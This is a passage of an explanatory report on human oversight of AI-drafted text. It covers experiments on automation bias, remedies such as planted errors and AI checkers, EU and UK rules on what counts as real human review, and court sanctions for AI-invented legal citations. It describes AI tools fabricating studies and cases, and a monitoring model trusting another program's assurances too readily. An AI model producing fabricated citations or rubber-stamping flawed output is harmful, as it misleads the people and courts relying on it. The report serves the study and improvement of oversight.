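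*AI Knows Best?* (2025) also found that, in decisions about tutoring, written reasoning from the AI made people more likely to follow its wrong suggestions, while highlighting passages in the text had no notable effect. According to *Trusting the Tool* (2026), which summarises earlier research, explanations reduce over-reliance when checking the AI's output is easier than doing the task alone. A link to the right page of the accounts therefore seems more useful to a press officer than a paragraph on why a 12% rise is plausible.

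The main drawback of checking each claim against its source is the time it takes. If a press release contains twenty claims and each takes two minutes to check, a reviewer needs forty minutes instead of ten. This method also misses omissions. To find a missing product recall, the reviewer has to start from the source and look for what the draft left out.

### Training on real errors

In *Automation*, a report for NASA, Skitka describes an experiment with 144 students on simulated flights. An automated aid gave six wrong instructions and failed to flag six events, although the screen showed accurate gauges and a map throughout. One group learned that they could verify the aid's instructions, and another learned that they had to. A third group also learned that people tend to make commission and omission errors with such aids, and how to avoid them.

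This third group followed an average of 2.59 of the six wrong instructions, compared with 3.84 in the first group and 3.31 in the second. The difference between the first two groups wasn't significant, so ordering people to verify achieved little. Displaying the word "Verify" beside each instruction didn't help either, which suggests that a label saying AI can make mistakes may not be enough. Even the best group still followed more than two-fifths of the wrong instructions, and none of the training reduced omission errors.

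Seeing a system fail may improve checking more than a warning does. In a loan experiment in *Challenging presumed technological superiority when working with (artificial) colleagues*, people who had seen a system fail deviated from its recommendations by about 50% more, on average, than people who had seen only correct ones. They relied on it less, but they may have departed from good recommendations as well as bad ones.

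Kupfer and colleagues also warned one group of participants that the hiring dashboard might make errors. In the first task, this group opened an average of 15 detailed pages about the applicants, compared with 8 in the control group. They didn't choose significantly better applicants, but they rated their own decisions more highly. Across the whole experiment, participants who opened more pages tended to make better choices. The extra checking may have helped, or careful people may have been better at the task anyway.

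For a press office, the best training material is probably its own mistakes, such as the invented university study and the "kilowatt-hours" that a reviewer wrongly shortened. Someone has to collect them and update the collection, because a new AI system may make different mistakes.

### Planted errors

Some airport X-ray machines insert a picture of a weapon into the image of a real bag and record whether the screener spots it. Kupfer and colleagues suggest that employers could do the same with AI tools by deliberately adding errors and pointing out the ones people overlook. For instance, a press office could add a false figure to one draft in twenty.

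This would let it measure a reviewer's detection rate, which can't be determined from its ordinary records. *Overreliance in Writing Tasks* (2026) proposes a different measure, based on how closely the final text resembles the AI's suggestions. That measure can identify a reviewer who changes almost nothing, but not one who changes the wrong things.

Planted errors also make errors less rare, which may keep reviewers alert. The visual search experiments give some reason to expect this, but also suggest that false alarms will increase. The employer should therefore count how often reviewers spoil correct passages as well as how often they find the planted errors.

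Measuring the press officer's detection rate takes more planted errors than a manager might expect. If she finds 10 out of 20, her true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 30% to 70%. If she finds 50 out of 100, the range narrows to about 40% to 60%. The employer also needs separate figures for invented studies and misspelled names. The planted errors need to resemble the system's real ones, or the press officer will learn to spot only the planted kind.

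A planted error could get published, so the software would have to restore the correct text automatically after the review. The health department should never plant bad medical advice in a live notice, but it could use drills instead. Reviewers may also resent secret tests, especially if managers use the results to discipline them.

### Second reviewers

Skitka's experiment gives little support for adding a second reviewer. Of the 144 students, 48 flew alone and 96 flew in pairs. Both members of a pair were responsible for monitoring, but only the pilot pressed the buttons, and the co-pilot also had multiplication problems to solve. The pairs made no fewer omission or commission errors than the students who flew alone.

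The co-pilots' arithmetic may have distracted them, but a second approver in a press office will usually have other work too. Skitka also cites research on social loafing, the tendency to put in less effort in a group. In one experiment, people watching a screen for brief flashes made more than twice as many errors in groups of three as they did alone.

A second reviewer can make the output worse. In the earlier example, one reviewer cuts the share of faulty texts from 5% to 3.45%. If a second reviewer catches half of the remaining errors but also spoils 1% of sound texts, the share falls to about 2.7%. But the first reviewer missed these errors, so they are probably harder to find. If the second reviewer catches fewer than about 28% of them, she adds more faulty texts than she removes.

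An employer can make the check more likely to work by giving the two people different jobs. The press officer might trace the figures while an engineer checks what the release claims about the pumps, without having seen her verdict. This takes more effort than asking a colleague to "have a quick look", but neither of them can assume that the other has done the work.

### AI checkers

A company can also ask another AI system to compare the draft with its sources and list possible errors. This system can read every release, and its checks don't become less thorough after forty flawless ones. Its effect on the human reviewer is less certain.

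In another of Skitka's experiments, half of the 80 students had an automated aid that alerted them to events on a simulated flight. The aid gave no alert for 6 of the 100 events. Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of those six, while students without it missed 0.18. But those with the aid still did better overall, responding correctly to about 89 events compared with 84. An AI checker could similarly help a press officer catch more errors in total while making her much worse at finding the ones it misses. She could reduce this risk by doing her own check before she reads its list.

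The checker may also miss the same errors as the drafting system. Suppose that two AI checkers each miss 20% of errors. If their misses are independent, both will miss only 4%. In general, the share that both miss is

*q*² + *ρq*(1 − *q*)

where *q* is the share that each misses and *ρ* is the correlation between their misses. With a correlation of 0.5, they miss 12% together, and with a correlation of 1, the second checker adds nothing. Two models that learned from much of the same text may both accept a popular myth about filter jugs. Using a model from another company might lower the correlation, but giving the checker the medical guidance to compare with the notice is probably more reliable than asking what it remembers.

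An AI checker can also be too trusting. *Trusting the Tool* examines whether a language model that looks for security flaws in software relies too heavily on another program's assurances. It tests remedies on the model that resemble those for people, including independent verification and having the model commit to an answer first. A checker may be less likely to question a quotation if it can see that the drafting system marked it "verified".

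### Redesigning the job

Checking can also be dull. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (Faas, Kerstan and colleagues, 2025) describes four workshops with 12 people who had experience of grading in psychology or computer science. Each participant had 20 minutes to oversee an AI system's marks for 82 test answers, or less than 15 seconds per answer. Most began by grading every answer themselves and comparing their marks with the AI's, which they found inefficient and frustrating. Some felt useless, bored or tired.

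Afterwards, the participants asked for a clear role, insight into how the AI system worked, a meaningful contribution and contact with other people. One participant had looked for students whom the AI might have failed unfairly, and enjoyed the task more than the others in the group. Another group wanted a "Board of Shame" where overseers could share odd answers. A press office could easily copy that idea and use the collected answers for training.

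Some of the participants' other requests could make checking worse. They wanted explanations and confidence scores, but raters in *Human-AI Complementarity* did worse when a wrong verdict came with a confidence score. They also wanted a human-like AI colleague to share responsibility with, but Faas and colleagues warn that such an interface may increase bias.

Two groups left out the button for accepting or rejecting each answer, so that overseers wouldn't feel obliged to regrade everything. Leaving it out may suit someone who monitors thousands of marks, but a press office needs a sign-off for each release. The office could let the officer approve a release only after she has recorded her sources.

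Green makes the related point that automating parts of a job can erode the skills people need for the rest. An employer could therefore have its reviewers write some releases without AI, though this would take up some of the time the AI saves. Faas and colleagues didn't measure whether any of their designs helped people catch errors, so their findings are better evidence of how to make the work bearable than of how to make it accurate.

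### Ranking the remedies

The table ranks the remedies by the strength of the evidence that they improve checking, but an employer needn't adopt them in that order. Claim-by-claim checking has less experimental support than forced pauses, but someone has to open the source to find out whether the university study exists.

| Remedy | Evidence that it improves checking | Main cost or risk |
|---|---|---|
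| **Forced pauses and questions** | Moderate: several experiments reduced over-reliance, though newer results are uneven. | Reviewers dislike them. |
| **Judging first** | Moderate: it reduces deference to the AI, but overall accuracy may not improve. | The reviewer loses some of the AI's help. |
| **Training on specific errors** | Moderate to weak: one experiment cut commission errors by about a third, but not omission errors. | Someone must keep the examples current. |
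| **Accountability** | Mixed: it helped students in some simulations, but not pilots or users of a hiring dashboard. | Reviewers may conform or become defensive. |
| **Claim-by-claim checking** | Indirect: experiments favour easy access to evidence over explanations. | It takes much longer and misses omissions. |
| **AI checkers** | Indirect: an imperfect aid improved overall performance in a flight simulation. | People miss what the checker misses. |
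| **Planted errors** | Untested on prose, but useful for measuring detection rates. | A planted error could be published. |
| **Job redesign** | Very weak: 12 people described what they wanted. | Some popular features may increase over-reliance. |
| **A second reviewer with the same task** | Unfavourable: pairs did no better than individuals in one experiment. | Each may rely on the other. |

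## What EU and UK law counts as real human review

Suppose the pump company also uses an AI system to rank job applicants, and a personnel officer clicks "reject" beside everyone near the bottom of the list. Under EU data protection law, it has long mattered whether a click like hers can change the outcome. Since August 2026, organisations have also had to label certain AI-written texts unless a person has properly reviewed them, so it now matters whether the press officer really reviews what she approves.

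### Decisions about people

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main data protection law, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. Rejecting someone for a job or a loan usually has such effects. An organisation can still automate the decision in some cases, for example with the person's explicit consent, but the person can then demand that a human look at it.

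An organisation can't avoid Article 22 just by putting an employee at the end of the process so that the decision is no longer "solely" automated. The EU's data protection authorities call this "fabricating human involvement" in guidelines they revised in 2018. Under the guidelines, whoever oversees the decision must have the authority and competence to change it, and should consider all the relevant data. The personnel officer would lack authority if her manager reversed every change she made, and she couldn't consider all the relevant data if she saw only the ranking. These requirements resemble causal power and epistemic access, two of the four conditions that Sterz and colleagues set for effective oversight. The guidelines don't include the other two, self-control and intentions, so an exhausted officer with full authority might still meet the requirements.

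In 2023, the Court of Justice of the EU applied Article 22 to a company that only supplied scores. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, calculates how likely people are to repay their debts. After a lender refused a woman a loan, she asked SCHUFA about her score, and SCHUFA explained its method only in outline. It argued that the lenders made the decisions. The court held that calculating the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. The German court that referred the case had found that banks almost always refused consumer loans to people with poor scores.

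A bank therefore can't take SCHUFA's score outside Article 22 just by having an employee sign the refusal. Whether Article 22 applies depends on how much the score influences the bank in practice, whatever the employee's formal powers. The court didn't specify how strong the influence has to be, and the score might fall outside Article 22 if a lender's staff often depart from it after looking at someone's income and savings.

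The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced the UK's version of Article 22. Under the Act, a decision is based solely on automated processing if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. The Act doesn't define "meaningful", but anyone applying the test must consider how far the decision relies on profiling, the automated analysis of someone's characteristics or behaviour. Ministers can also specify by regulation what does or doesn't count. The Act allows more automated decisions than EU law does, provided that people can obtain human intervention and contest the result, and it keeps the tightest limits for decisions that use sensitive data such as health records. If the personnel officer worked in Leeds and her click were found not to be meaningful involvement, her employer would usually have to offer applicants these safeguards, but not stop using the system.

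The AI Act, the EU's main law on AI, has more detailed rules on oversight of "high-risk" systems. These include many systems that employers use in hiring and banks use to judge creditworthiness. Article 14 requires makers to design high-risk systems so that overseers can understand the systems' limits, remain aware of automation bias, disregard or reverse the output, and stop the systems. Article 26 requires organisations that use these systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

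These duties don't apply yet, because EU lawmakers have postponed the rules on high-risk systems. According to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), the rules will apply from 2 December 2027 to uses such as hiring and lending, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products such as medical devices.

### Which published texts need a label

Article 50(4) of the AI Act, which has applied since 2 August 2026, requires deployers who use AI to generate or alter text to disclose this if they publish the text to inform the public on matters of public interest. They needn't disclose it if the text has undergone human review or editorial control and a person or organisation holds editorial responsibility for publishing it. Some police uses are also exempt. Human review doesn't exempt deepfakes (AI-made images, audio and video that look or sound authentic),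 which a separate part of the article covers.

The most detailed interpretation is the European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (July 2026). They aren't binding, and only the Court of Justice can interpret the AI Act authoritatively, but national authorities will probably rely on them.

Under the guidelines, a text is published if a fairly large and indeterminate number of unrelated people can read it, even if they have to pay. It informs the public if it aims to communicate knowledge, opinions or facts. It deals with a matter of public interest if the subject is relevant to society at large, even if only locally, and merits public debate or scrutiny. The Commission's list of such subjects is very broad, ranging from politics and public health to cultural developments that people may debate.

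The Commission also gives examples:

| Text | Does Article 50(4) cover it? |
|---|---|
| A weather institute's storm warning on social media | Yes |
| A newspaper website's AI summary of a human-written article about a town council's decision | Yes |
| Passages that AI altered in an article comparing diets for people with a particular disease | Yes |
| Reports with investor information on a listed company's website | Yes |
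| Advertisements and product descriptions | No, unless they make claims about matters such as health, consumer safety or sustainability |
| A fantasy novel | No |
| A news summary that a chatbot shows only to the person who asked for it | No, because nobody has published it |
| A consultant's advice to a client on complying with regulations | No |

The health department's boil-water notice is clearly covered, like the storm warning. The pump company's press release is a harder case. Its sales figure is investor information if the company's shares trade on a stock exchange, but otherwise it may interest hardly anyone outside the company. Even then, a statement that its pumps save energy comes close to a sustainability claim. It is also unclear whether a release that the company only emails to forty journalists counts as published. Mondaq's *Commission Assesses Code Of Practice On Transparency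 Of AI-generated Content* advises that the disclosure duty applies regardless of audience size, but this is hard to reconcile with the Commission's test for text, which excludes closed private groups.

The duty falls on the deployer, which is normally the organisation. Employees who use AI on its instructions aren't separate deployers, so the press officer wouldn't have to pay the fine for a missing label. A company that commissions an advertisement from an agency, without deciding whether or how the agency uses AI, isn't a deployer either. The US law firm Jones Walker infers in *Label Me This* (2026) that a brand probably is a deployer if it selects the AI tools or directs their use.

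Organisations that only pass on other people's content aren't deployers, although the Commission encourages them to keep any labels in place. As far as anyone knows, the newspapers that ran the Sun-Times reading list had no say in whether its author used AI. If the list had appeared in an EU newspaper after August 2026, the newspaper might therefore not have owed its readers a label, even if book recommendations count as a matter of public interest.

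### Review and control

According to the European Commission, human review means that one or more people with relevant knowledge and professional judgement deliberately examine the substance of the text and, at a minimum, check its facts. Editorial control means that a responsible editorial entity, such as an editor-in-chief, controls the text in practice and has the authority to approve, alter or reject its substance. These decisions must rest on substantive grounds, such as factual errors or untrustworthy sources.

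Only editorial control requires the power to stop a text. Because human review is enough by itself, an organisation can apparently rely on a reviewer who can't block publication. For example, an engineer who checks every claim in a press release has reviewed it, even if the press office is free to ignore her corrections. A company that did ignore her corrections would struggle to argue that the text had undergone review, but the guidelines don't discuss such a case.

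The fact-checking minimum is probably the hardest part to satisfy. Rereading a release without checking it against the accounts doesn't meet it. "Fact-checking the accuracy of the content" most naturally means checking every factual claim, although a company short of time could argue for checking only the important ones. The minimum is also easy to overlook, because the European Commission's Q&A page, *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act*, repeats both definitions but mentions fact-checking only in connection with editorial control.

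Under the guidelines, correcting spelling or grammar isn't enough to count as human review, and neither is having an editorial policy, running an automated check or giving cursory approval without engaging with the substance. In one of the Commission's examples, an AI system reviews and edits AI-generated articles and a human editor then makes a superficial grammar check, so the articles need a label. A company can use an AI checker to help its human reviewer, but not to replace her.

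The press officer who corrected a product name and clicked "approve" would therefore fail the test. The health department's officer would also fail if he approved the boil-water notice without asking anyone whether filter jugs make water safe. He might pass if he rang the duty doctor, because the Commission allows several people to carry out a review and the doctor would supply the medical knowledge.

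The law requires the reviewer's check to be meaningful, but it sets no standard for how many errors she must find. If she compares each figure with the accounts and misreads one, the text has still undergone human review, so the exception can apply even though the text is wrong. Some errors would still be evidence against the company. For example, an invented study in a published text suggests that nobody looked it up.

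### Editorial responsibility

The exception also requires someone to hold ultimate legal responsibility for publishing the text, including its review. This can be an individual, an editorial board or the publishing company. The European Commission draws partly on EU media law for this idea, where editorial responsibility means effective control over how content is selected and organised. Organisations outside the media, such as a water company or a public agency, can also take on this responsibility and use the exception.

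The identity and contact details of the responsible person, organisation or function should be public and easy to find. A reader who spots a false claim then knows where to complain. But the company can meet this requirement by publishing its own name and a general email address, without making anyone inside it accountable for deciding what gets published.

Readers may also never see the details, because the Commission says an organisation may put them in its website's terms and conditions or in the small print of a printed publication. A page that qualifies for the exception may therefore show no sign that AI wrote the text or that a person checked it. The Commission doesn't allow an AI label to appear only in terms of use, because people often don't read them.

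### Changes after sign-off

If an AI system modifies, supplements or reformulates a text after sign-off, the European Commission treats the result as AI-generated or altered text, and the exception no longer applies if the change is substantive. For example, if an AI tool shortens the press release for the company's website after the press officer has signed it off, the company can't rely on her review. It has to label the shortened version or, presumably, have someone review it again.

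The guidelines don't explain what makes a change substantive. Moving a comma probably isn't substantive, but translating a text almost certainly is. The Commission lists an AI-supported translation as exempt only after human review. Small changes to the wording can matter more than large changes to the layout. If an AI tool turns "may cut energy use" into "will cut energy use", the one-word change makes the claim much stronger.

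The rule covers only changes made by AI. If a colleague rewrites the headline by hand at the last minute, the exception apparently still applies. A company that wants its sign-offs to be meaningful would need a stricter rule of its own.

Meta's AI tool can also automatically change an ad after the advertiser has approved it. For example, a shoe company might approve an ad stating that its boots contain 30% recycled rubber, and the tool might change this to "recycled boots". The ad may need a label because it makes a claim about sustainability, and nobody at the company has reviewed the version that customers see.

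The duty to label falls on whoever took responsibility for the decision to use the tool and for how it was used. If the shoe company left the feature on, it is probably the deployer. If it turned the feature off and Meta turned it back on, the company has a good argument that Meta is the deployer. Meta's new terms make advertisers solely responsible for such changes, but a private contract may not determine who counts as the deployer under the Act.

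### Records under the Code of Practice

Organisations can use a voluntary code to show that they comply. The *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (Bontcheva, Bechmann and colleagues, June 2026) sets out commitments for makers of AI systems and, in a separate section, for deployers. Mondaq reports that the Commission found the code adequate on 8 July but noted that following it isn't conclusive evidence of compliance. The deployers' section had 219 signatories by 18 November, including Lufthansa, the advertising group Dentsu and several communications agencies (European Commission, 2026).

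Commitment 4 of this section concerns human review. Media companies that already work under editorial standards and media regulation can rely on their existing procedures. Every other signatory must have a policy for reviewing or controlling texts before publication and for making sure that someone holds editorial responsibility. The policy can build on existing processes and should be proportionate to the organisation's size and resources. It must include at least:

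- the name, role and contact details of the person or organisation with editorial responsibility
- an overview of the organisational measures and the staff that ensure adequate review or control, and that someone assumes editorial responsibility, before publication

Signatories also have to publish contact details for whoever is responsible, if these aren't already public. They may record more, such as the nature of the review or what the AI system contributed, but they are explicitly not required to document individual reviews. Another commitment requires them to document how they handle disclosure. They may include real examples, but these don't amount to a record of every text.

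The pump company could therefore satisfy Commitment 4 with a two-page policy. If an authority later asked whether anyone had checked a particular press release, the policy would show only that someone was responsible for checking releases. But under the Commission's guidelines, having a policy isn't enough, so a company that keeps only the records the code requires may be unable to prove that a given text qualified for the exception.

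The code is also less precise than the Act about which texts need a label. It refers to texts that had no review or control "and" for which nobody holds editorial responsibility, which suggests that a text needs a label only if both conditions are met. Under the Act, either condition is enough. A signatory should therefore label a text that an expert has checked but for which nobody has accepted editorial responsibility.

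Organisations that don't sign the code have to demonstrate compliance another way. The European Commission suggests that they compare their own measures with the code's, and warns that authorities will probably need more detailed information from them. These organisations can also point to relevant professional standards.

### A sustainability report from draft to publication

Suppose the pump company is listed on an EU stock exchange and wants to publish its yearly sustainability report on its website. The report informs investors and the public about the environment, so it needs a label unless it qualifies for the exception. The Commission's examples of qualifying texts include AI-generated sustainability reports reviewed by professionals in relevant functions, such as compliance.

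Before drafting starts, the company gives editorial responsibility to its head of corporate reporting and puts her contact details in the website's legal notice. The company also chooses the AI system, which makes the company the deployer.

The system drafts the report from the company's energy records. One sentence attributes an 18% fall in emissions, from 50,000 to 41,000 tonnes, to more efficient machinery. Another cites a university study of pump efficiency. The communications team corrects the grammar and improves the layout. If the company published the report now, it would have to label the text as AI-generated, because nobody has examined the substance.

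An energy engineer then compares the figures with fuel invoices and meter readings. The totals are right, but she remembers that the company closed its Polish factory, which had emitted 7,000 tonnes the year before. Excluding that factory, emissions fell from 43,000 to 41,000 tonnes, or by less than 5%. She rewrites the sentence to say so. A compliance officer looks for the university study, can't find it and deletes the reference. Someone who knew nothing about the company could have confirmed the 18% fall and left the misleading explanation in place, so the Commission has good reason to ask for reviewers with relevant knowledge.

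The head of corporate reporting approves the corrected version. She saves the approved file with the reviewers' names and a list of the documents they checked. Commitment 4 doesn't require these records, but they would let the company show an authority how it reviewed this report.

Two days later, the web team asks an AI system to translate the report into German and write a summary for the home page. The summary again attributes the whole 18% to efficient machinery. Neither text has had human review, so the company must label them or have someone review them. A German-speaking colleague of the engineer compares the translation with the approved report, and the engineer corrects the summary. If the web team had also let the AI system rewrite parts of the English report, the company would have had to review that report again.

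The company can now publish all three texts without a label. If the engineer had been away, the company could have labelled only the summary. Under the code, it would have needed to place a visible "AI" icon or an equivalent label at the top of the summary or near its headline. Bontcheva and colleagues provide an EU icon, with one version for AI-generated text and another for AI-modified text.

The exception removes only the duty to label. If the report misled investors or customers about emissions, the company could still be liable under other laws, with or without a label.

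### Fines and enforcement

An organisation that fails to label a text that requires a label can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For small and medium-sized companies, the maximum is whichever is lower. A large company with a turnover of €200 million could therefore be fined up to €15 million, and a small agency with a turnover of €2 million up to €60,000. EU institutions can be fined up to €750,000. Authorities must consider how serious the breach was, how long it lasted and whether it was deliberate, and they may reduce the fine if the organisation followed the code.

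National market surveillance authorities do most of the enforcement, according to the European Commission. Its AI Office is responsible only in limited cases, and the European Data Protection Supervisor enforces the rules against EU institutions. The authorities can act on their own initiative or on a complaint from anyone with grounds to suspect a breach.

No authority appears to have announced a fine under Article 50(4) by early December 2026. The duty had applied for only four months by then, so the absence of fines is weak evidence of how strictly authorities will enforce it. It also means that nobody has yet tested the Commission's definition of human review in court. Older texts will rarely lead to a court case, because organisations don't have to label anything they published before 2 August 2026, though they do have to label a text that AI drafted before that date if they publish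 it afterwards.

### Claims of review that outsiders can't see

A company can avoid the label by claiming that someone reviewed a text, and readers usually can't check this. It also has a reason to make the claim. Jones Walker mentions industry research that reportedly found that people clicked substantially less on ads that disclosed their use of generative AI. European Law Blog's *Full Steam Ahead, But Towards What?* summarises studies in which AI labels made people find headlines less accurate and less worth sharing, whether or not they were true. Readers assumed that AI had written everything without human oversight.

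Suppose two companies publish AI-drafted reports without properly checking them. One honestly labels its report. The other tells itself that a manager's quick glance was a review and leaves the label off. Readers will trust the honest company less. They may also trust the other company more than they would if labels didn't exist, because seeing labels on some content can make unlabelled content seem more truthful, as the European Law Blog post also reports. The studies had mixed results and many involved images, so the size of this effect for company reports is uncertain, but companies have an incentive to exaggerate their reviews regardless of its size.

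Jones Walker is more favourable to the exception. It says companies can omit the label only if they take on "real human responsibility for accuracy". That describes what the Commission wants, but Article 50(4) doesn't penalise inaccuracy. A company breaches the article if it publishes an unreviewed report without a label, even if the report is accurate, but not if it reviews a report properly and still publishes a false figure. The article therefore gives companies a reason to review their reports, or at least to be able to claim they did, and leaves the consequences of errors to other laws.

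Requiring a label on every AI-drafted text would remove the incentive to lie about reviews, but also a reason to do them, because the engineer's work would no longer make any visible difference to the report. Many readers would probably stop noticing the label if most corporate texts carried one, and the Commission warns that people can become blind to notices they see too often. So the exception is worth keeping if authorities can tell real reviews from fake ones.

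Outsiders can sometimes help. Chris Rudge found the invented references in Deloitte's report without any power over it, and someone like him could now complain to an authority about a similar text in the EU. But he would need grounds to think that AI had produced it. Makers of AI systems must mark their output so that software can detect it, but the code requires no hidden watermark in text below 200 tokens (the word fragments that language models process), or roughly 150 English words. In longer plain text, the watermark may be unreliable, so makers are allowed to restrict the detection tool to verified experts. A reader who suspects a press release only because of its style will seldom be able to test it.

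The objection is therefore strongest for texts whose errors aren't obvious, such as a sustainability report that attributes a factory closure to efficient machinery. An authority could still investigate the report, but under Commitment 4 it might receive only a policy and a job title. The most direct remedy would be a short record for each text of who the reviewer was, which version she approved and what she checked it against. She could invent this too, but an authority could compare it with the accounts or ask her about it.

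Keeping these records would take time, particularly for an organisation that publishes dozens of short texts a day. The European Commission's question-and-answer page, *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content*, also stresses that the code adds no obligations to those in the Act. Newspapers have a better reason to resist keeping them, because a list of what an editor checked could expose a confidential source. But Commitment 4 already treats media companies separately, and a pump company's fuel invoices don't need that protection.

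## How signing duties work for lawyers who use AI

A court rule makes lawyers responsible for what they file in US federal court, whereas the pump company can decide whether anyone is responsible for its press releases. Lawyers have been citing AI-invented cases since at least 2023, so their record is evidence of what a strong form of accountable gatekeeping can achieve.

### What a signature certifies

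Rule 11 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure covers most documents that lawyers file in federal civil cases. At least one lawyer must sign each document, or the party must sign it if he has no lawyer. By presenting the document to the court, the lawyer certifies that, to the best of her knowledge after "an inquiry reasonable under the circumstances", she has no improper purpose, such as causing delay, and her legal arguments are supported by existing law or by a serious argument for changing it. She also certifies, on the same basis, that her factual claims have evidence behind them, or probably will after further investigation, and that her denials of the other side's claims have a basis.

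A lawyer who reads a precedent carefully but misjudges its meaning hasn't necessarily broken Rule 11. *Johnson v. Dunn* (2025), from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Alabama, explains that the rule sets an objective standard, so sincerity doesn't protect a lawyer who never looked the precedent up. The rule once said that signing a document certified that the signer had read it. Its drafters removed this in 1993 as unnecessary because the other duties "obviously require" reading the document, according to the official notes in Crushendo's *Rule 11*.

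If the other side thinks the lawyer has broken the rule, it must normally send her its complaint and give her 21 days to withdraw the document before asking for a sanction. A judge can also act without a request from the other side, but must then find that her conduct was worse than careless. Any sanction must be limited to what is needed to deter her and others from repeating the conduct.

The signer can delegate the research and the drafting, but not the responsibility. In 1989, the US Supreme Court called this responsibility "personal, nondelegable". If a signer could blame her trainee, and the trainee could blame the software, neither would have much reason to check. The rule applies whoever or whatever wrote the draft, so it covers AI without mentioning it. In March 2026, a federal appeals court fined two Tennessee lawyers $15,000 each for false citations without expressly finding that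 they had used AI. The court emphasised that a lawyer must personally read and verify every citation, however it was generated, according to LawNext's *Sixth Circuit Slaps Steep Sanctions on Two Lawyers for Fake Citations* (2026). A California court took a similar view of delegation in a case described in Reason's *AI-Generated Briefing Must Be Cite-Checked by Lawyer, Not Just a Paralegal* (2026).

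Even so, lawyers often sign court documents without considering what their signature means, as Richmond (2025) observes in *The Deceptively Simple Rule 11 Signature Requirement*.

### The American Bar Association's advice

The American Bar Association (ABA), a national lawyers' organisation, published Formal Opinion 512 on generative AI in July 2024. The opinion isn't binding, according to Business Law Today's *ABA Ethics Opinion on Generative AI Offers Useful Framework*, but it applies the ABA's model ethics rules to AI. Lawyers should never rely on AI output without "an appropriate degree of independent verification or review", according to LawNext's *In First Ethics Ruling on Gen AI* (2024).

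The appropriate amount of checking depends on the tool and the task. For example, a lawyer who has tested a tool on a sample of contracts needn't reread every contract it later summarises. The opinion is stricter about court documents. Before filing one, a lawyer must review the AI's analysis and citations and correct any errors.

The opinion also accepts that a lawyer may need to check less if the tool is designed for legal work and she has reason from experience to trust it. This is risky advice, because people tend to check less after a tool has done well, whether or not it is reliable. Tools designed for legal work also invent things. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) cites a 2025 article that found hallucination rates of 17% to 33% in legal research systems that retrieve real documents before answering. Those systems may have improved since, but a lawyer can't tell by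 how much from a few good answers.

### Mata v. Avianca

The first well-known case began with a passenger's injury claim against the airline Avianca. One of his lawyers used ChatGPT to research a reply to Avianca's request to dismiss the claim, and a colleague signed the reply without reading the cases it cited. At least six of them didn't exist, according to Charlotin's *AI Hallucination Cases*, a database of court decisions about such errors. After Avianca's lawyers and the judge questioned the cases, the passenger's lawyers stood by them and filed supposed copies of the opinions, which ChatGPT had also written.

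In June 2023, Judge P. Kevin Castel fined the two lawyers and their firm $5,000 jointly. He also made them write to their client and to every real judge whose name appeared on an invented opinion. He found that they had acted in bad faith and punished them for failing to ensure that their filings were accurate and for defending the invented cases instead of promptly correcting the record.

### Ayinde and Al-Haroun

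The English High Court considered two cases together in June 2025. In one, *Ayinde*, a barrister for a homeless man had cited five non-existent cases in a claim against the London borough of Haringey. She denied using AI but couldn't coherently explain where they had come from. The court concluded that she had either deliberately included false citations or used AI and lied about it.

In *Al-Haroun*, a man suing Qatar National Bank for about £90 million did legal research with AI tools, and his solicitor used it without checking. Of the 45 citations, 18 were to cases that didn't exist. The solicitor apologised and said he had relied on his client. The court replied that a lawyer isn't entitled to rely on a client for the accuracy of citations.

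Rule 11 doesn't apply in England, but lawyers' professional duty not to mislead the court led to much the same result there. The court referred both lawyers to their regulators. It also held that the barrister's conduct was serious enough for contempt proceedings, but decided not to start them, partly because she was very junior and there were questions about her training and supervision. According to Head Topics' *CPS Prosecutor Cites Fictitious AI Case in High Court Rape Trial*, Dame Victoria Sharp, one of the two judges, called on the lawyers' professional bodies to consider urgently how to prevent such errors.

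### Johnson v. Dunn

In the Alabama case, two lawyers were responsible for AI output without knowing it came from AI. William Cranford, of the law firm Butler Snow, drafted two motions for a former head of the state's prisons, whom a prisoner was suing. Matthew Reeves, a partner who supervised him, added citations from ChatGPT without looking them up. Cranford corrected the grammar and typing errors, then signed and filed both motions. He told the court that he didn't normally check citations his supervisors added.

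William Lunsford, who led the practice group, also had his name on both motions. He hadn't read the first. He scanned the second and replied within about 15 minutes that he had no changes. He saw no need to look closely because Reeves had already reviewed it. The prisoner's lawyers found five false citations in the two motions.

Judge Anna Manasco sanctioned all three. She wrote that Cranford could have found the problem with even a spot check, and that Lunsford had neither checked the citations nor asked anyone else to. Each had assumed that the draft was right or that somebody else would check it. Hanson describes errors passing through several sign-offs in marketing departments in the same way, but here a judge could question each person about what he had done.

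Two other lawyers' names were on the motions. One had only received copies of the drafts by email, and Cranford had included the other's name by mistake. Manasco released both, so a printed name alone doesn't make someone responsible. She also released the firm, which had warned its lawyers about AI errors in 2023 and required written permission to use ChatGPT for research.

Rule 11 doesn't cover motions about discovery, the exchange of evidence before trial, so Judge Manasco used the court's inherent power to punish misconduct. That power requires bad faith or something equivalent, and she held that the lawyers' complete failure to check qualified. Butler Snow argued that real cases supported the same legal points. She called that "a stroke of pure luck" and refused to reduce the sanction, because a lighter one would tempt other lawyers who already felt sure of their conclusions.

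Manasco thought a fine would be too weak. She reprimanded the three publicly, removed them from the case and referred them to the state bar. They also had to give a copy of her order to the clients, opposing lawyers and judges in all their other pending cases. She argued that there wouldn't be so many similar cases if fines and embarrassment worked. This doesn't quite follow, since fines and embarrassment might have prevented even more cases.

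Other courts have been more lenient with lawyers who received a document late. In November 2026, a Delaware magistrate judge found that three lawyers had broken professional rules over AI-invented authorities, but sanctioned only two (Keckley, 2026, *2 Attys Fined For AI Citation Errors But Local Counsel Spared*). The third said he had received the document at the last minute, but he still took responsibility.

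### Fletcher v. Experian

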